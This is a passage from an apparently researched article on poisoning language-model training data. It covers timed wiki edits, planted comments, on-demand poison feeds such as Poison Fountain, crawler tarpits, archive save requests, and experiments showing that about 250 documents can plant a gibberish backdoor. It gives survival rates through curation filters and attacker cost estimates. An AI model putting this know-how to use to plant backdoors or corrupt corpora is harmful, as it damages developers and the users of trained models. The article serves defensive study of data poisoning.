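The two percentages also have different denominators. One is a share of crawled pages, and the other is a share of a finished corpus, after filters have removed most of what the crawler collected. Correcting for this makes the hypothetical all-out attack look more severe. If pages with comments pass curation about as often as other pages, planted comments would appear in around 2.4% of documents in the finished corpus (0.034 × 0.719). Those documents would still be mostly other people's writing, with a few dozen planted words in each.

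A single timed edit had about a 1 in 15 chance of reaching a Wikipedia dump in 2022, allowing for reverts but not for curation. A single comment, once it is on a page, has about a 1 in 25 chance of reaching the corpus after curation, assuming it isn't deleted. Neither route is clearly easier on these numbers. The main advantage of comments is that they can be posted in so many places that no single group of volunteers would see them all.

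### Advertisements never reach the text

An advertiser can also put words on other people's pages by paying an advertising network to show an ad on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in the December archive and found no text advertisements. Of the slots, 92.9% held only an empty placeholder.

Common Crawl saves a page's code as the server sends it and does not run the scripts inside it. Most advertisements appear only after a script in the reader's browser has run an auction for the space, so Common Crawl does not copy them.

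Some other crawlers do run scripts, so the researchers visited 10,000 of the pages again with a crawler that behaves like a browser and waits for the auctions to finish. Most of the slots now filled, but about three quarters of them held the advertisement in a separate embedded frame, whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, but this was automatic topic suggestions and stray code, not text from advertisers. Browser makers separated frames for security, but the separation also keeps advertisements out of training text. The test left out sponsored articles and advertisements that a site's owner places directly, which can be part of the page itself.

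### What rewriting removes

To test the pipelines that rewrite crawled pages with a language model, Graf and colleagues inserted several kinds of content into pages that had passed all the filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted content | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters following a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word following a trigger | 1.0% |
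| The trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer itself | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company's product is better than another's | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing usually removes a trigger that is a meaningless string of letters, because the string adds nothing to the meaning of the text. The harmful answer often survives and still damages the corpus, but without the trigger it is no longer a backdoor. If only 6.7% of triggers survive, an attacker who wanted 250 documents with the trigger intact would have to try about 2.8 million pages instead of 190,000.

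A false claim in ordinary language is much harder to remove this way, because a paraphrase is meant to keep the meaning. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text with planted claims of this kind, and the models shifted towards the favoured company. Rewriting therefore happens to protect fairly well against artificial triggers, but poorly against propaganda. A developer who also trains on the original pages loses the protection against triggers. The researchers suggest that pipelines could instead treat comments separately from the main text of a page, which would address both triggers and propaganda.

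### One megabyte in a small language

The same amount of planted text can matter very little or a great deal, depending on how much other text curation keeps. Carlini and colleagues gave the example of adding one megabyte of text, about the length of a very long novel, to Common Crawl, where it would make up 2.5 billionths of the whole crawl. If that text got through the curation for CC-100, a collection of web text sorted into about 100 languages, it would make up about 1 part in 83,000 of the English text but 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

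The Oromo figure looks too high. It implies a corpus of only 11 megabytes, but *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced CC-100, lists about 0.1 gibibytes of Oromo text, or a little over 100 megabytes. One megabyte would then be about 1% of the corpus. Carlini and colleagues may have used the size of a compressed file, which would be several times smaller than the uncompressed text.

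Even 1% is around four million times the text's share of the raw crawl. Curation raises the share this much because sorting by language removes almost everything else but keeps the planted text. For a language with little writing online, an attacker has to compete only with the few pages that end up in the same file.

Filling a megabyte would take more than 4,000 surviving comments of 37.5 words each, and there may not be enough Oromo pages with comment sections to hold them. Someone could reach a megabyte far sooner by publishing whole articles on their own site. The HalfLife estimate doesn't cover Oromo pages, because its filters keep only English.

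### Propaganda for crawlers

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites seem to attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that their operators are publishing for search engines and language models. The operators' intentions are hard to prove, but their method depends on publishing a large volume of material. They control the sites, so no moderator will remove an article before a crawler arrives, and they gain nothing from knowing when it will visit.

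## Poison Fountain and Nepenthes: pages generated when a crawler asks for them

The Pravda network's articles are online before any crawler visits, so a researcher can read them first. Some other sites run a program that generates a page only when a crawler requests it.

Generating a page on request is the extreme case of frontrunning. The server writes the text when the crawler requests it, so the operator doesn't have to predict the capture time, nobody can review the page beforehand, and the text gets into the copy however short the moderation delay is. Shuffling the crawl order would make no difference. A delay before publication would help only if someone looked for bad pages in the meantime, because there is no edit for a volunteer to revert.

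Generating pages on request works only on websites whose owners cooperate, so nobody can use it to put a false sentence into a Wikipedia article.

### A poison feed and two traps

Poison Fountain, a feed that began around the start of 2026, is meant to damage language models. It answers every request with new text and code that contain deliberate errors. Website owners can link to the feed or have their own servers pass crawlers' requests on to it, in which case they don't see the text before the crawler does. They also don't control how the generator changes. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Yage Zhang and colleagues followed the project's Reddit forum and counted 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, all of which took effect without any action by the site owners.

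On the project's website, quoted by Futurism, the organisers agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. They write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A member told The Register, a technology news site, that regulation could not stop a technology that had already spread around the world. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the organisers took inspiration from research showing that poisoning attacks are practical. One objection is that a model trained on broken code would pass it on to its users, most of whom have no say in how AI is developed. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage".

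Nepenthes and Iocaine are traps, often called tarpits, whose main purpose is to waste a crawler's time or keep it away from the real site. A pseudonymous programmer, Aaron B, released Nepenthes in January 2025. Every page it generates links to more generated pages, so a crawler can follow the links forever, and the pages load slowly on purpose. In 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Aaron B said that stories about aggressive crawling had prompted the release, including one in which OpenAI's crawler had requested pages from a single website more than 3 million times in a day. Aaron B also described the program as partly an artwork, made out of rage by someone who no longer believed that boycotts or votes would change anything. OSnews warns that Nepenthes also catches search engines' crawlers, so a site that uses it will disappear from search results.

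Gergely Nagy wrote Iocaine to keep his own websites online. In an interview with Open Source Security (2026), he said he had first answered suspected bots with error messages, but some crawlers then came back in greater numbers and better disguised. Junk pages kept them busy, and he could recognise crawlers that later followed the links on those pages. Human visitors are supposed to see the normal site. He said that during one surge of about 4,000 requests a second, the sites on his rented server were offline for a few hours.

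Zhang and colleagues tested how well the trap works by sending a crawler into a private copy of Iocaine and into an ordinary site with similar pages. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine it found more than four new addresses for every page it fetched, and it still had 5,053 left to fetch when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests.

Trapping and poisoning overlap. Nepenthes can fill its pages with the output of a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words followed the previous one in a source text. Its website suggests an "offensive" use, letting crawlers take as much of this text as they can store. Iocaine's original documentation described the program as "purely about generating garbage". Its current documentation emphasises reducing server load, but ends by urging readers to make AI poisoning the norm.

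### What the crawlers took away

Commercial AI crawlers request generated pages in large numbers. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website for a fictional company that generated its pages on request and did nothing to slow or block bots. The site served a billion requests in five months, including 151 million from OpenAI's GPTBot and 63 million from Anthropic's ClaudeBot. About 97% of the requests were for different addresses, so the crawlers rarely requested the same page twice and had little chance to detect changes in its text.

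However, AI companies do not publish what their crawlers store, and they may have discarded all of the generated pages their crawlers requested. Zhang and colleagues therefore searched Common Crawl's public index. They started with 173 possible addresses from Reddit posts and kept eight endpoints, public addresses where a tool was reportedly serving generated pages. They downloaded every archived page from each endpoint and checked its contents. The crawls from January to June 2026 contained tool output from three of the eight endpoints.

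| Endpoint | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made trap | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

Only 14 of the 704 captures came from the service designed to corrupt training data, and the rest came from traps. If each of the six crawls held about 2.1 billion pages, the 704 captures make up roughly 1 in 18 million pages in the archive.

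Zhang and colleagues also found 4,353 distinct documents of generated text in Common Crawl from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, nearly eight times the 564 from the other three endpoints together. They left the 4,353 out of their main count because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed the two sites.

All three endpoints in the table belonged to the people who built the tools. Poison Fountain's plan depends on other website owners joining in, and there is little evidence that they have. One of the five endpoints with no captured output was an independent Poison Fountain site, and Common Crawl had no record of it. Of the other four, one blocked AI crawlers, one returned only "too many requests" messages, one built its text in the visitor's browser, where Common Crawl could not capture it, and one served ordinary blog pages.

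### One page in FineWeb

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the generated pages in the FineWeb training corpus. FineWeb's crawls stop in June 2025, before any of the 704 captures and before Poison Fountain existed, so they could only look for earlier pages from the same Nepenthes maze. Common Crawl had captured 53 of these in 2025, 36 of them in two crawls. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb that came from those two crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one of the 36 pages.

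The page is Markov text. One sentence mentions both the Red Sox and the Dutch and ends "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language detector gave the page a score of 0.985 for English. FineWeb's timestamp matches the time of Common Crawl's capture to the second, which is good evidence that both copies came from the same visit.

One page is about what the researchers' own tests predict. When they ran the archived Nepenthes pages from 2026 through a reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% survived. The crawl that supplied the FineWeb page had captured 34 pages from the maze, and

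34 × 0.030 ≈ 1

The expected count is so low that finding none or three would also have been unsurprising, so the match is only weak evidence that 3.0% is accurate. But it shows that a page written for a crawler can end up in a corpus that developers download.

### Errors in two thirds of the output

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 to test whether its output is as wrong as its makers intend. Three annotators examined a sample of 322. They counted a document as defective if it contained a false factual claim, broken logic, a call to a programming function that doesn't exist, or a misuse of a real one. By majority vote, 219 of the 322 documents, or 68.0%, had at least one defect. The rate was 66.5% for code and 69.6% for text.

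Many of the errors are easy to miss. One otherwise normal sports news item reports a baseball game by the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. In one piece of code, every line is valid but two branches are swapped, so the code writes an empty value when it has real data to save. The annotators agreed very closely, but they examined only Poison Fountain's output, so there is no comparable figure for ordinary code and documentation, which also contain mistakes.

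Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, so its effect on a model is unknown. Nagy told Open Source Security that he had been serving about 30 million junk pages a day, and that a study had found that about 200 malicious pages could make a model useless. The study he seems to have had in mind had a much narrower result: 250 documents could plant a backdoor that made models produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Millions of unrelated junk pages do not teach a model to respond to any one trigger. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers also said that the backdoor was unlikely to pose significant risks in the most advanced models.

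A commenter on OSnews pointed out another difficulty for the trap builders, which is that crude junk is easy to filter out, but the more realistic a fake page becomes, the less harm it does in training. Poison Fountain is meant to avoid this problem by serving text that is realistic in style but wrong in substance. Training experiments would have to determine whether such text is common enough in a large corpus to matter.

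### Filters check form, not truth

Poison Fountain's code passes through curation almost as easily as real code. Zhang and colleagues ran it through the filters of StarCoder2, a project that trained models on public source code, and 93.6% survived, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered GitHub files. The filters did not noticeably reduce the share of defective code, which was 66.5% of audited documents before filtering and 65.2% after.

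That result depends on the researchers' assumption that somebody uploads Poison Fountain's code to a public repository. StarCoder2 takes its files from such repositories, not from web pages. Software that automates these uploads already exists, but the study does not measure how much of the code has reached public repositories.

The results for text vary enormously from one pipeline to another.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
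|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, generated by the researchers | 5.6% to 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

Poison Fountain's text survives FineWeb and C4 at a higher rate than the ordinary web does, mostly because the pipelines discard non-English pages. Among raw pages that pass the language filter, 33.2% survive FineWeb and 46.8% survive C4. Poison Fountain's survival rate is much lower than this under FineWeb and slightly higher under C4.

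Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, and both pipelines also remove nearly all genuine documentation of this kind (see the technical documentation row). FineWeb's 13.0% and DCLM-baseline's 0.1% are therefore not partial successes at catching bad information. A single rule about the text's surface form accounts for almost all the removals of Poison Fountain's text, and it removes the real manuals too. DCLM-baseline is also strict in general, keeping only 1.2% of a sample of FineWeb text, which had already passed one pipeline.

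Some pipelines also use a trained classifier, a small model that scores the quality of each page. These classifiers were no better at spotting errors. When the researchers applied DCLM-baseline's classifier directly, 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text scored high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. In the full pipeline, earlier rules removed nearly all of Poison Fountain's text before the classifier could score it.

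The text in the blogger's home-made trap is as meaningless as Nepenthes's, but 69.1% of the trap's archived pages survived the FineWeb pipeline. Zhang and colleagues made pages in the same format, filled them with their own meaningless random text, and then changed one surface feature at a time. Between 0% and 91.9% of the pages survived FineWeb, depending on the version.

Checking billions of pages for truth would be much harder than checking their form. The researchers gave six language models the same instructions as the human annotators and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.57 against the human labels, while the annotators scored 0.92 with each other. The models did worst on broken logic and misused functions, which can't be detected without reading the whole document. All six models were small or older, so current ones may well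 do better. Running them on every page of a crawl would be expensive, but AI companies may already include such checks in their private pipelines.

### Text that never appears twice

A developer who searches a corpus for a known Poison Fountain error, such as the Fort Worth Astros, can find only the document that the error came from, because the feed writes something new for each request. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach by extracting names, phrases, version numbers and fragments of code from their 2,000 responses and counting how often each one appeared. Every error that the annotators had confirmed appeared exactly once.

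The only recurring material was harmless text that the generator had taken from its sources: licence notices and the names of real functions and people. Searching for this text brings up ordinary pages. The researchers also tried flagging any name in the code that was missing from a large reference list of real ones, but when tested on genuine code, this method wrongly flagged 61.5% of the names as invented.

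Lists of hashes fail for the same reason, since each response has a different hash from the last. Removing duplicates does not help much either. It removed only 16 of the 525 captures from Poison Fountain and Nepenthes. It did cut the home-made trap's 179 captures to 55 documents, because that trap reuses a small stock of pages.

Nepenthes is easier to investigate than Poison Fountain because it generates the same text every time for a given address, while Poison Fountain produces a different document on each visit. Someone who finds a strange passage in a corpus can open the original address and see the passage again if the Nepenthes maze is still running with the same settings.

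Zhang and colleagues therefore relied on Common Crawl's records of where and when it captured each page. A curator can use the same records to remove everything from a known endpoint without reading the text. This does not work when a website forwards crawlers' requests to the feed, because the text then appears under the website's own address. Human visitors to that website see only its normal pages.

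## The Wayback Machine and Software Heritage: archives that outsiders can ask to make a copy

A website owner who links to Poison Fountain still has to wait for a crawler to visit. Some archives will send a crawler to almost any public page on request, so the person who asks can roughly choose when the copy is made.

The best known of these archives is the Wayback Machine, a public collection of old web pages run by the Internet Archive, an American nonprofit library. Anyone can type an address into its Save Page Now form, and the crawler fetches the page straight away. The requester gets a permanent address for the copy, according to the help page *Save Pages in the Wayback Machine*. According to the Internet Archive's *The Wayback Machine's Save Page Now is New and Improved* (2019), the archive was saving hundreds of millions of pages a day, tens of millions of them at users' request.

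Software Heritage, an archive of source code, has a similar form named Save Code Now. According to Software Heritage's *How to archive reference code*, users can submit the address of a repository, the online folder where a project keeps its code, without an account. The archive then copies the repository with its full development history. This can take just a few hours if the repository is on a major hosting site, but takes longer if the site is new to the archive, because staff must first approve the request. Software Heritage also crawls popular hosting sites regularly, and its *Request archival* documentation describes how programs can submit many repositories at once.

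### When the requester picks the moment

Suppose that someone edits a page, requests a copy at once, and the archive takes a time d to make it. The copy includes the edit if d is no longer than the moderation delay, Δ:

d ≤ Δ

Because the attacker can ask for a copy, they don't have to predict when one will be made. But the archive must respond before a moderator removes the malicious edit. An edit that lasts ten minutes will be copied if the archive responds in one minute, but not if it takes three hours.

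That calculation fits web pages better than code. Most repositories record every change, and a maintainer who undoes a bad change usually adds a new entry without erasing the old one. Software Heritage copies the whole history, so it will normally capture the bad version even if it visits after the change is undone. Whether that version enters a dataset then depends on which versions the dataset's maker takes from the archive. If the maker takes only the newest archived version of each project, the bad version has to be the newest one at the last capture before the maker takes the data.

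Requests to Software Heritage can also help defenders. A maintainer who has just removed bad code can press the archive's "Save again" button to make the clean version the newest archived one. Software Heritage also points users to a tool that sends these requests automatically from GitHub.

Requesting a copy of something also doesn't give anyone the power to change it. Outsiders can edit most Wikipedia articles directly, but they can change a popular software project only if its maintainers accept the change. Attackers can put bad code in their own repositories, but nobody else will revert it there, so they don't need to time the copy.

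### From the archive to a training corpus

The BigCode project built The Stack v2, a very large collection of source code, from the Software Heritage archive and used it to train the StarCoder2 models. The filters for these models let through nearly all of Poison Fountain's code. A repository full of such code, archived through a Save Code Now request, could therefore end up in a later corpus of the same kind, unless the corpus's maker excluded it for another reason, such as its licence.

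The connection to training data is weaker for the Wayback Machine. HPLT, a European project that publishes multilingual training text, has used some of the Internet Archive's own large crawls, but no well-known corpus appears to depend on the pages that users save one at a time.

Asking an archive to save a page can also indirectly bring a training crawler to the live page within days. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) came across this in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, a study of eight web archives that take requests. They made web pages at addresses too long and random to guess, asked each archive to save 195 of them, and recorded who visited afterwards. Perma.cc publishes a list of the addresses it has just saved. Within a week, visitors unconnected with the archive had made 2,759 requests for the pages saved there, compared with 95 for those saved in the Wayback Machine. Two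 crawlers accounted for most of Perma.cc's extra visits, and one of them was Bytespider, which gathers training data for the Chinese company ByteDance. It is unknown whether ByteDance kept any of the text.

Nobody has publicly reported a timed poisoning attempt through either the Wayback Machine or Software Heritage. The risk is an inference from how the archives work. It seems smaller than the risk for Wikipedia's dumps, because developers use those dumps directly and outsiders can edit the text.

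### Changing how an archived page looks

Archives can also serve as evidence. If someone finds a strange sentence in a corpus but not on the live page, a Wayback Machine copy from around the capture time might show whether the sentence was ever there, provided that the archive displays what the website served.

Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, in *Rewriting History* (2017), showed that it sometimes did not. They found three kinds of weakness, none of which required breaking into the archive:

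- The archive's software rewrites a page's internal addresses so that pictures and scripts load from the archive. Where this failed, the viewer's browser loaded them from today's web, and whoever now owned the address could choose what appeared.
- Browsers normally stop material embedded from one website from altering another website's page around it. The archive served everything from a single address, which removed the barrier.
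- If the archive had never saved some part of a page, it filled the gap with the copy nearest in time, however distant. The present owner of that part's address could publish something new there and use Save Page Now to put it into a page from years before.

To demonstrate the first weakness, the researchers bought an abandoned domain that a 2011 copy of the Reuters home page still relied on. They replaced a headline and a photograph, took a screenshot and switched the attack off.

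Lerner's dissertation, which includes a version of the study, reports how common the weaknesses were. The right-hand column gives the number of sites where an attacker could have changed the whole page without planting anything before the archive copied it.

| Websites | Any weakness | Complete control, no advance planning |
|---|---|---|
| 2,692 sites from yearly top-500 lists | 73% | 38% |
| 7,000 sites sampled from top-million lists | 80% | 65% |

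(The dissertation's introduction gives 74% for complete control of the top sites, which seems inconsistent with the 38% in its results and looks more like the figure for any weakness.) These percentages make the weaknesses sound easier to exploit than they were. Only the owner of a particular domain could attack a particular page, and just over half of the potential attackers on the top-500 sites could reach only one site. Lerner knew of no one who had used the weaknesses maliciously.

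Rosenthal (2017), in *Attacking (Users Of) The Wayback Machine*, objected that the title *Rewriting History* was misleading, because an archive can repair a faulty display but cannot recover lost or damaged files. The objection matters even more for training data, because a curation pipeline that reads an archive's stored files is unaffected by how a browser would display them. The first two weaknesses leave the stored page unchanged, and the third adds a new file under its true date. These attacks therefore would not normally poison a corpus, though they could mislead a person investigating a poisoned one.

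The Internet Archive responded quickly. In a comment on Rosenthal's post, the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, wrote that the archive now instructed browsers not to load material from outside it. The archive also added a feature that lists when it captured each part of a page, so anyone who checks can see a recent insertion into an old page.

The first repair was incomplete. In 2025 Kirchner and colleagues found that the instruction was missing from some parts of the Wayback Machine's site, which let a publisher keep changing its own archived pages. They showed that publishers could do the same in seven of the eight archives. The exception was Archive.Today, which keeps a page's final appearance and discards its scripts. The researchers call publishers' ability to change their archived pages "previously unheard-of", which slightly overstates its novelty. Lerner had already described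 website owners preparing their own pages for later alteration, but Kirchner and colleagues were the first to show that it worked in nearly all the archives.

A website could also recognise the crawlers of all eight archives and serve them a different page, which better display software cannot prevent. The Wayback Machine's crawler was easy to spot because all 19 of its internet addresses belonged to the Internet Archive's own network. A website could therefore give the archive a clean page and a training crawler a poisoned one. An investigator who compared the corpus with the archive would then find an unaltered copy of the clean page, which the training crawler never received.

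Kirchner and colleagues told all eight archives about their findings in April 2025, and seven replied. Perma.cc released a series of patches, and the Internet Archive and Archive.Today discussed possible fixes with the researchers.

### Why the same archived page gives different hashes

*Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an outsider can detect later changes to an archived page by comparing hashes computed at different times. The researchers opened 16,627 pages from 17 public archives in an automated browser, 39 times each over 14 months. Each time, they computed a single hash for the page and everything embedded in it, leaving out the banners that archives add.

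Over 39 downloads, 88.45% of the pages gave at least two different hashes, and 16.06% gave a new hash every time. About 40% had changed by the second download, within two days.

Part of the reason is that the typical page in the study had 32 embedded parts, such as images and style sheets, and a change in any of them changes the combined hash. If each part had an independent 99% chance of staying the same, all 32 would stay the same with probability 0.99³², or about 72%, so more than a quarter of such pages would fail the check each time.

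Most of the changes that Aturban and colleagues traced had innocent causes. One archived page contained a script that picked one of three banner pictures at random. Another was missing an image when the researchers first opened it. Their visit prompted the archive to fetch the image from the live web, so the page had a different hash the next day. A spam-protection service used by one archive disguised e-mail addresses differently on each visit. Other changes occurred when servers failed temporarily, or when archives upgraded their software or moved to new addresses. The researchers conclude that, at a large scale, this constant change can be impossible to distinguish from tampering.

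None of this applies to the files in which an archive stores its captures, which stay fixed and can be checked with ordinary hashes. Most public archives don't let outsiders download these files, but Common Crawl does. Software Heritage builds the hash into each item's identifier, so anyone with a copy can recompute the identifier and verify that nobody has modified the item (Computational Infrastructure for Geodynamics, 2021). This method suits source code because the archive provides the file itself and doesn't have to reassemble a page. The identifier doesn't help if the file was already bad when the archive captured it.

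*Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (Aturban, Alam and colleagues, 2019) proposed publishing the hashes of archived pages in several independent archives, so that verifying a page would not depend solely on the archive that holds it. The later results suggest that this method would eventually produce a false alarm for most pages.

Comparing whole copies from independent archives is cruder but can work better. In 2018 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid said hackers had added offensive posts to archived copies of her old blog. The Internet Archive found no sign of tampering. Rosenthal, who followed the dispute in the comments below his post, found it more persuasive that the Library of Congress and Archive.Today held the same posts. An attacker would have had to alter all three collections, which store their copies differently.

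### What an archive can take back

During the dispute, someone added a line to the robots.txt file on Reid's live blog, which gives instructions to crawlers. The Wayback Machine's software detected the line and automatically stopped showing any saved copies of the blog, without the archive's staff knowing. The exclusion was to last as long as the line stayed on the live site, which suggests that the archive had hidden the copies rather than deleted them.

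A website owner who discovered poisoned text could have used the same mechanism to withdraw it from public view, and an attacker who owned a website could have used it to hide the evidence once a corpus had copied the text. The Internet Archive had already stopped obeying robots.txt files on US government and military websites in April 2017, and Lerner noted that it hoped to do the same more widely.

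Skrenta explained that Common Crawl, by contrast, does not edit past crawls. Anyone who downloads an old crawl in bulk therefore still gets pages that the public search tools now hide.

Software Heritage cannot quietly correct a file either, since changing one character would give the file a different identifier. It can add the repaired version beside the bad one. But the identifiers make a bad file much easier to trace. One principle in Software Heritage's *Frequently Asked Questions* is that companies that train models on the archive must identify the initial training data "fully and precisely". A developer that keeps a list of identifiers can find out with a single search whether a known bad file is in the corpus, though the search would miss a copy with one extra space.

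Hiding or deleting the archive's copy does not change a corpus already built from it. The corpus's maker has to remove the text and publish a new version, and every developer who downloaded the old version has to replace it. A model trained on the old version has still learned from the bad text.

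## Training experiments: how much poisoned text changes a model

A poisoned passage in a training corpus may have no noticeable effect on the model. Training software feeds the model small batches of text. After each batch, it slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts that text a little better. The adjustment from one false sentence is tiny, and billions of other sentences can outweigh or reverse it. Before releasing a model, developers also train it further on example conversations and on comparisons between better and worse answers, which may remove the poison's effect.

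Researchers study these effects by adding poisoned text to a corpus and training models on it. This guarantees that the text is included, so their results apply only to an attacker whose text has already made it into the training data.

### Four behaviours at a fixed percentage

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) were the first to follow poison from the original training corpus to a finished chatbot. (Yage Zhang, who studied Poison Fountain, is a different researcher.) They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained every model further on clean data and checked which poisoned behaviours remained.

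| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Present after later training? |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the private text in its prompt | Yes | Yes, and in all but the smallest model it leaked more than a hand-written attack did |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Favouring one product, or a false fact, in comparisons | No | Yes, as a consistent bias |

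The models never properly learned the backdoor for harmful requests, so its failure doesn't show that safety training removed it. Even before safety training, they could not reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this behaviour may need more poison than the others.

They also tried smaller amounts of poison for the simplest behaviour, gibberish. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% was still clearly effective after later training. The lowest rate they tested was 0.0001%, and they do not claim a clear effect at that rate.

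To argue that an attacker could really control 0.1% of a corpus, they used the 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they sampled from, and

0.065 × 0.043 ≈ 0.0028

or about 0.28% of all the training text (they give 0.27%). This is much too generous to the attacker, because it treats a share of articles as a share of text. But the 0.001% result needs far less. It corresponds to about one in every 4,300 tokens of the Wikipedia portion.

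The experiment also couldn't show whether the percentage of poisoned text matters or the total amount. All the models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always a million poisoned tokens. Developers normally train larger models on more text, so if the percentage matters, attacks get harder as models grow.

### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the corpus by keeping the number fixed while the clean text grew. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power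 efficiently, though some in the two smaller sizes got half or double that amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team ran every combination three times.

The poisoned text was again meant to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

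The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack did not get weaker. If anything, the smallest model was the least affected. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others, according to a graph in Anthropic's summary.

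The results fit the earlier experiment more closely when the two are compared by number of poisoned tokens. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 100 of them contained 168,000 tokens and 250 contained 420,000. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a million poisoned tokens clearly worked, and the next smaller amount tested was 100,000. Both studies are consistent with a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens for this behaviour.

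Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model had seen predicted success much better than the rate did. But the model needed to see more poisoned examples in total when batches contained many of them. The researchers suspect that a model must be adjusted a certain number of times to learn a backdoor, however many poisoned examples go into each adjustment.

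The researchers did not plant complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code or taking harmful actions as an agent, in the original training corpus. They write that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack, because they had not shown that a backdoor survives realistic later training. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would still be enough for models with many more than 13 billion parameters.

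### What the count means for a frontrunner

A backdoor that needs a fixed number of documents is more worrying than one that needs a fixed percentage of the training data, because an attacker can choose how many edits to make but can't control how much other text a developer collects. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If a gibberish backdoor needed 0.001% of that, an attacker would have to get about 89,000 documents of 1,680 tokens into the corpus. At the 6.5% success rate estimated for Wikipedia in 2022, this would take almost 1.4 million timed edits. If 250 documents are enough, it would take about 3,850. Even 3,850 is probably too low, since editors would notice hundreds of tokens of gibberish sooner than most bad edits.

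A similar objection applies to the estimate of 190,000 pages for comments, which assumed that the attacker needs 250 poisoned documents. The comments in that calculation averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens, 3% of the poisoned text that Souly and colleagues used. They did not test whether shorter documents work equally well. If the effect depends on the total amount of text, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the corpus and would have to try around 6.5 million pages.

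Anthropic, by contrast, argues in its summary that attackers' main difficulty was getting their text into a corpus at all, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page "could always simply make the webpage bigger". Frontrunning is a way of getting text in, so on this view a single well-timed edit might have as much effect as hundreds.

No experiment has tested this, and there is some reason to doubt it. If most of one huge page ended up in a few batches, the model would get few separate adjustments from it, and the German backdoor took more examples to learn under that condition. A developer who cuts long pages into pieces and shuffles them would spread the poison out again. Wikipedia gives attackers a different advantage because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, developers often give its text extra weight in training. If they do this by repeating the articles, the model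 trains on each captured edit several times.

Counts are less relevant to someone who wants to make a model worse at everything, as the organisers of Poison Fountain do. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much random poison raised a model's perplexity on clean text, meaning how much worse the model became at predicting it. The damage roughly followed a power law,

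Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. The same quantity of junk is a smaller share of a larger corpus, so by this formula it does less harm there. The 14 documents from Poison Fountain that reached Common Crawl in the first half of 2026 would make no measurable difference.

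### Planted opinions

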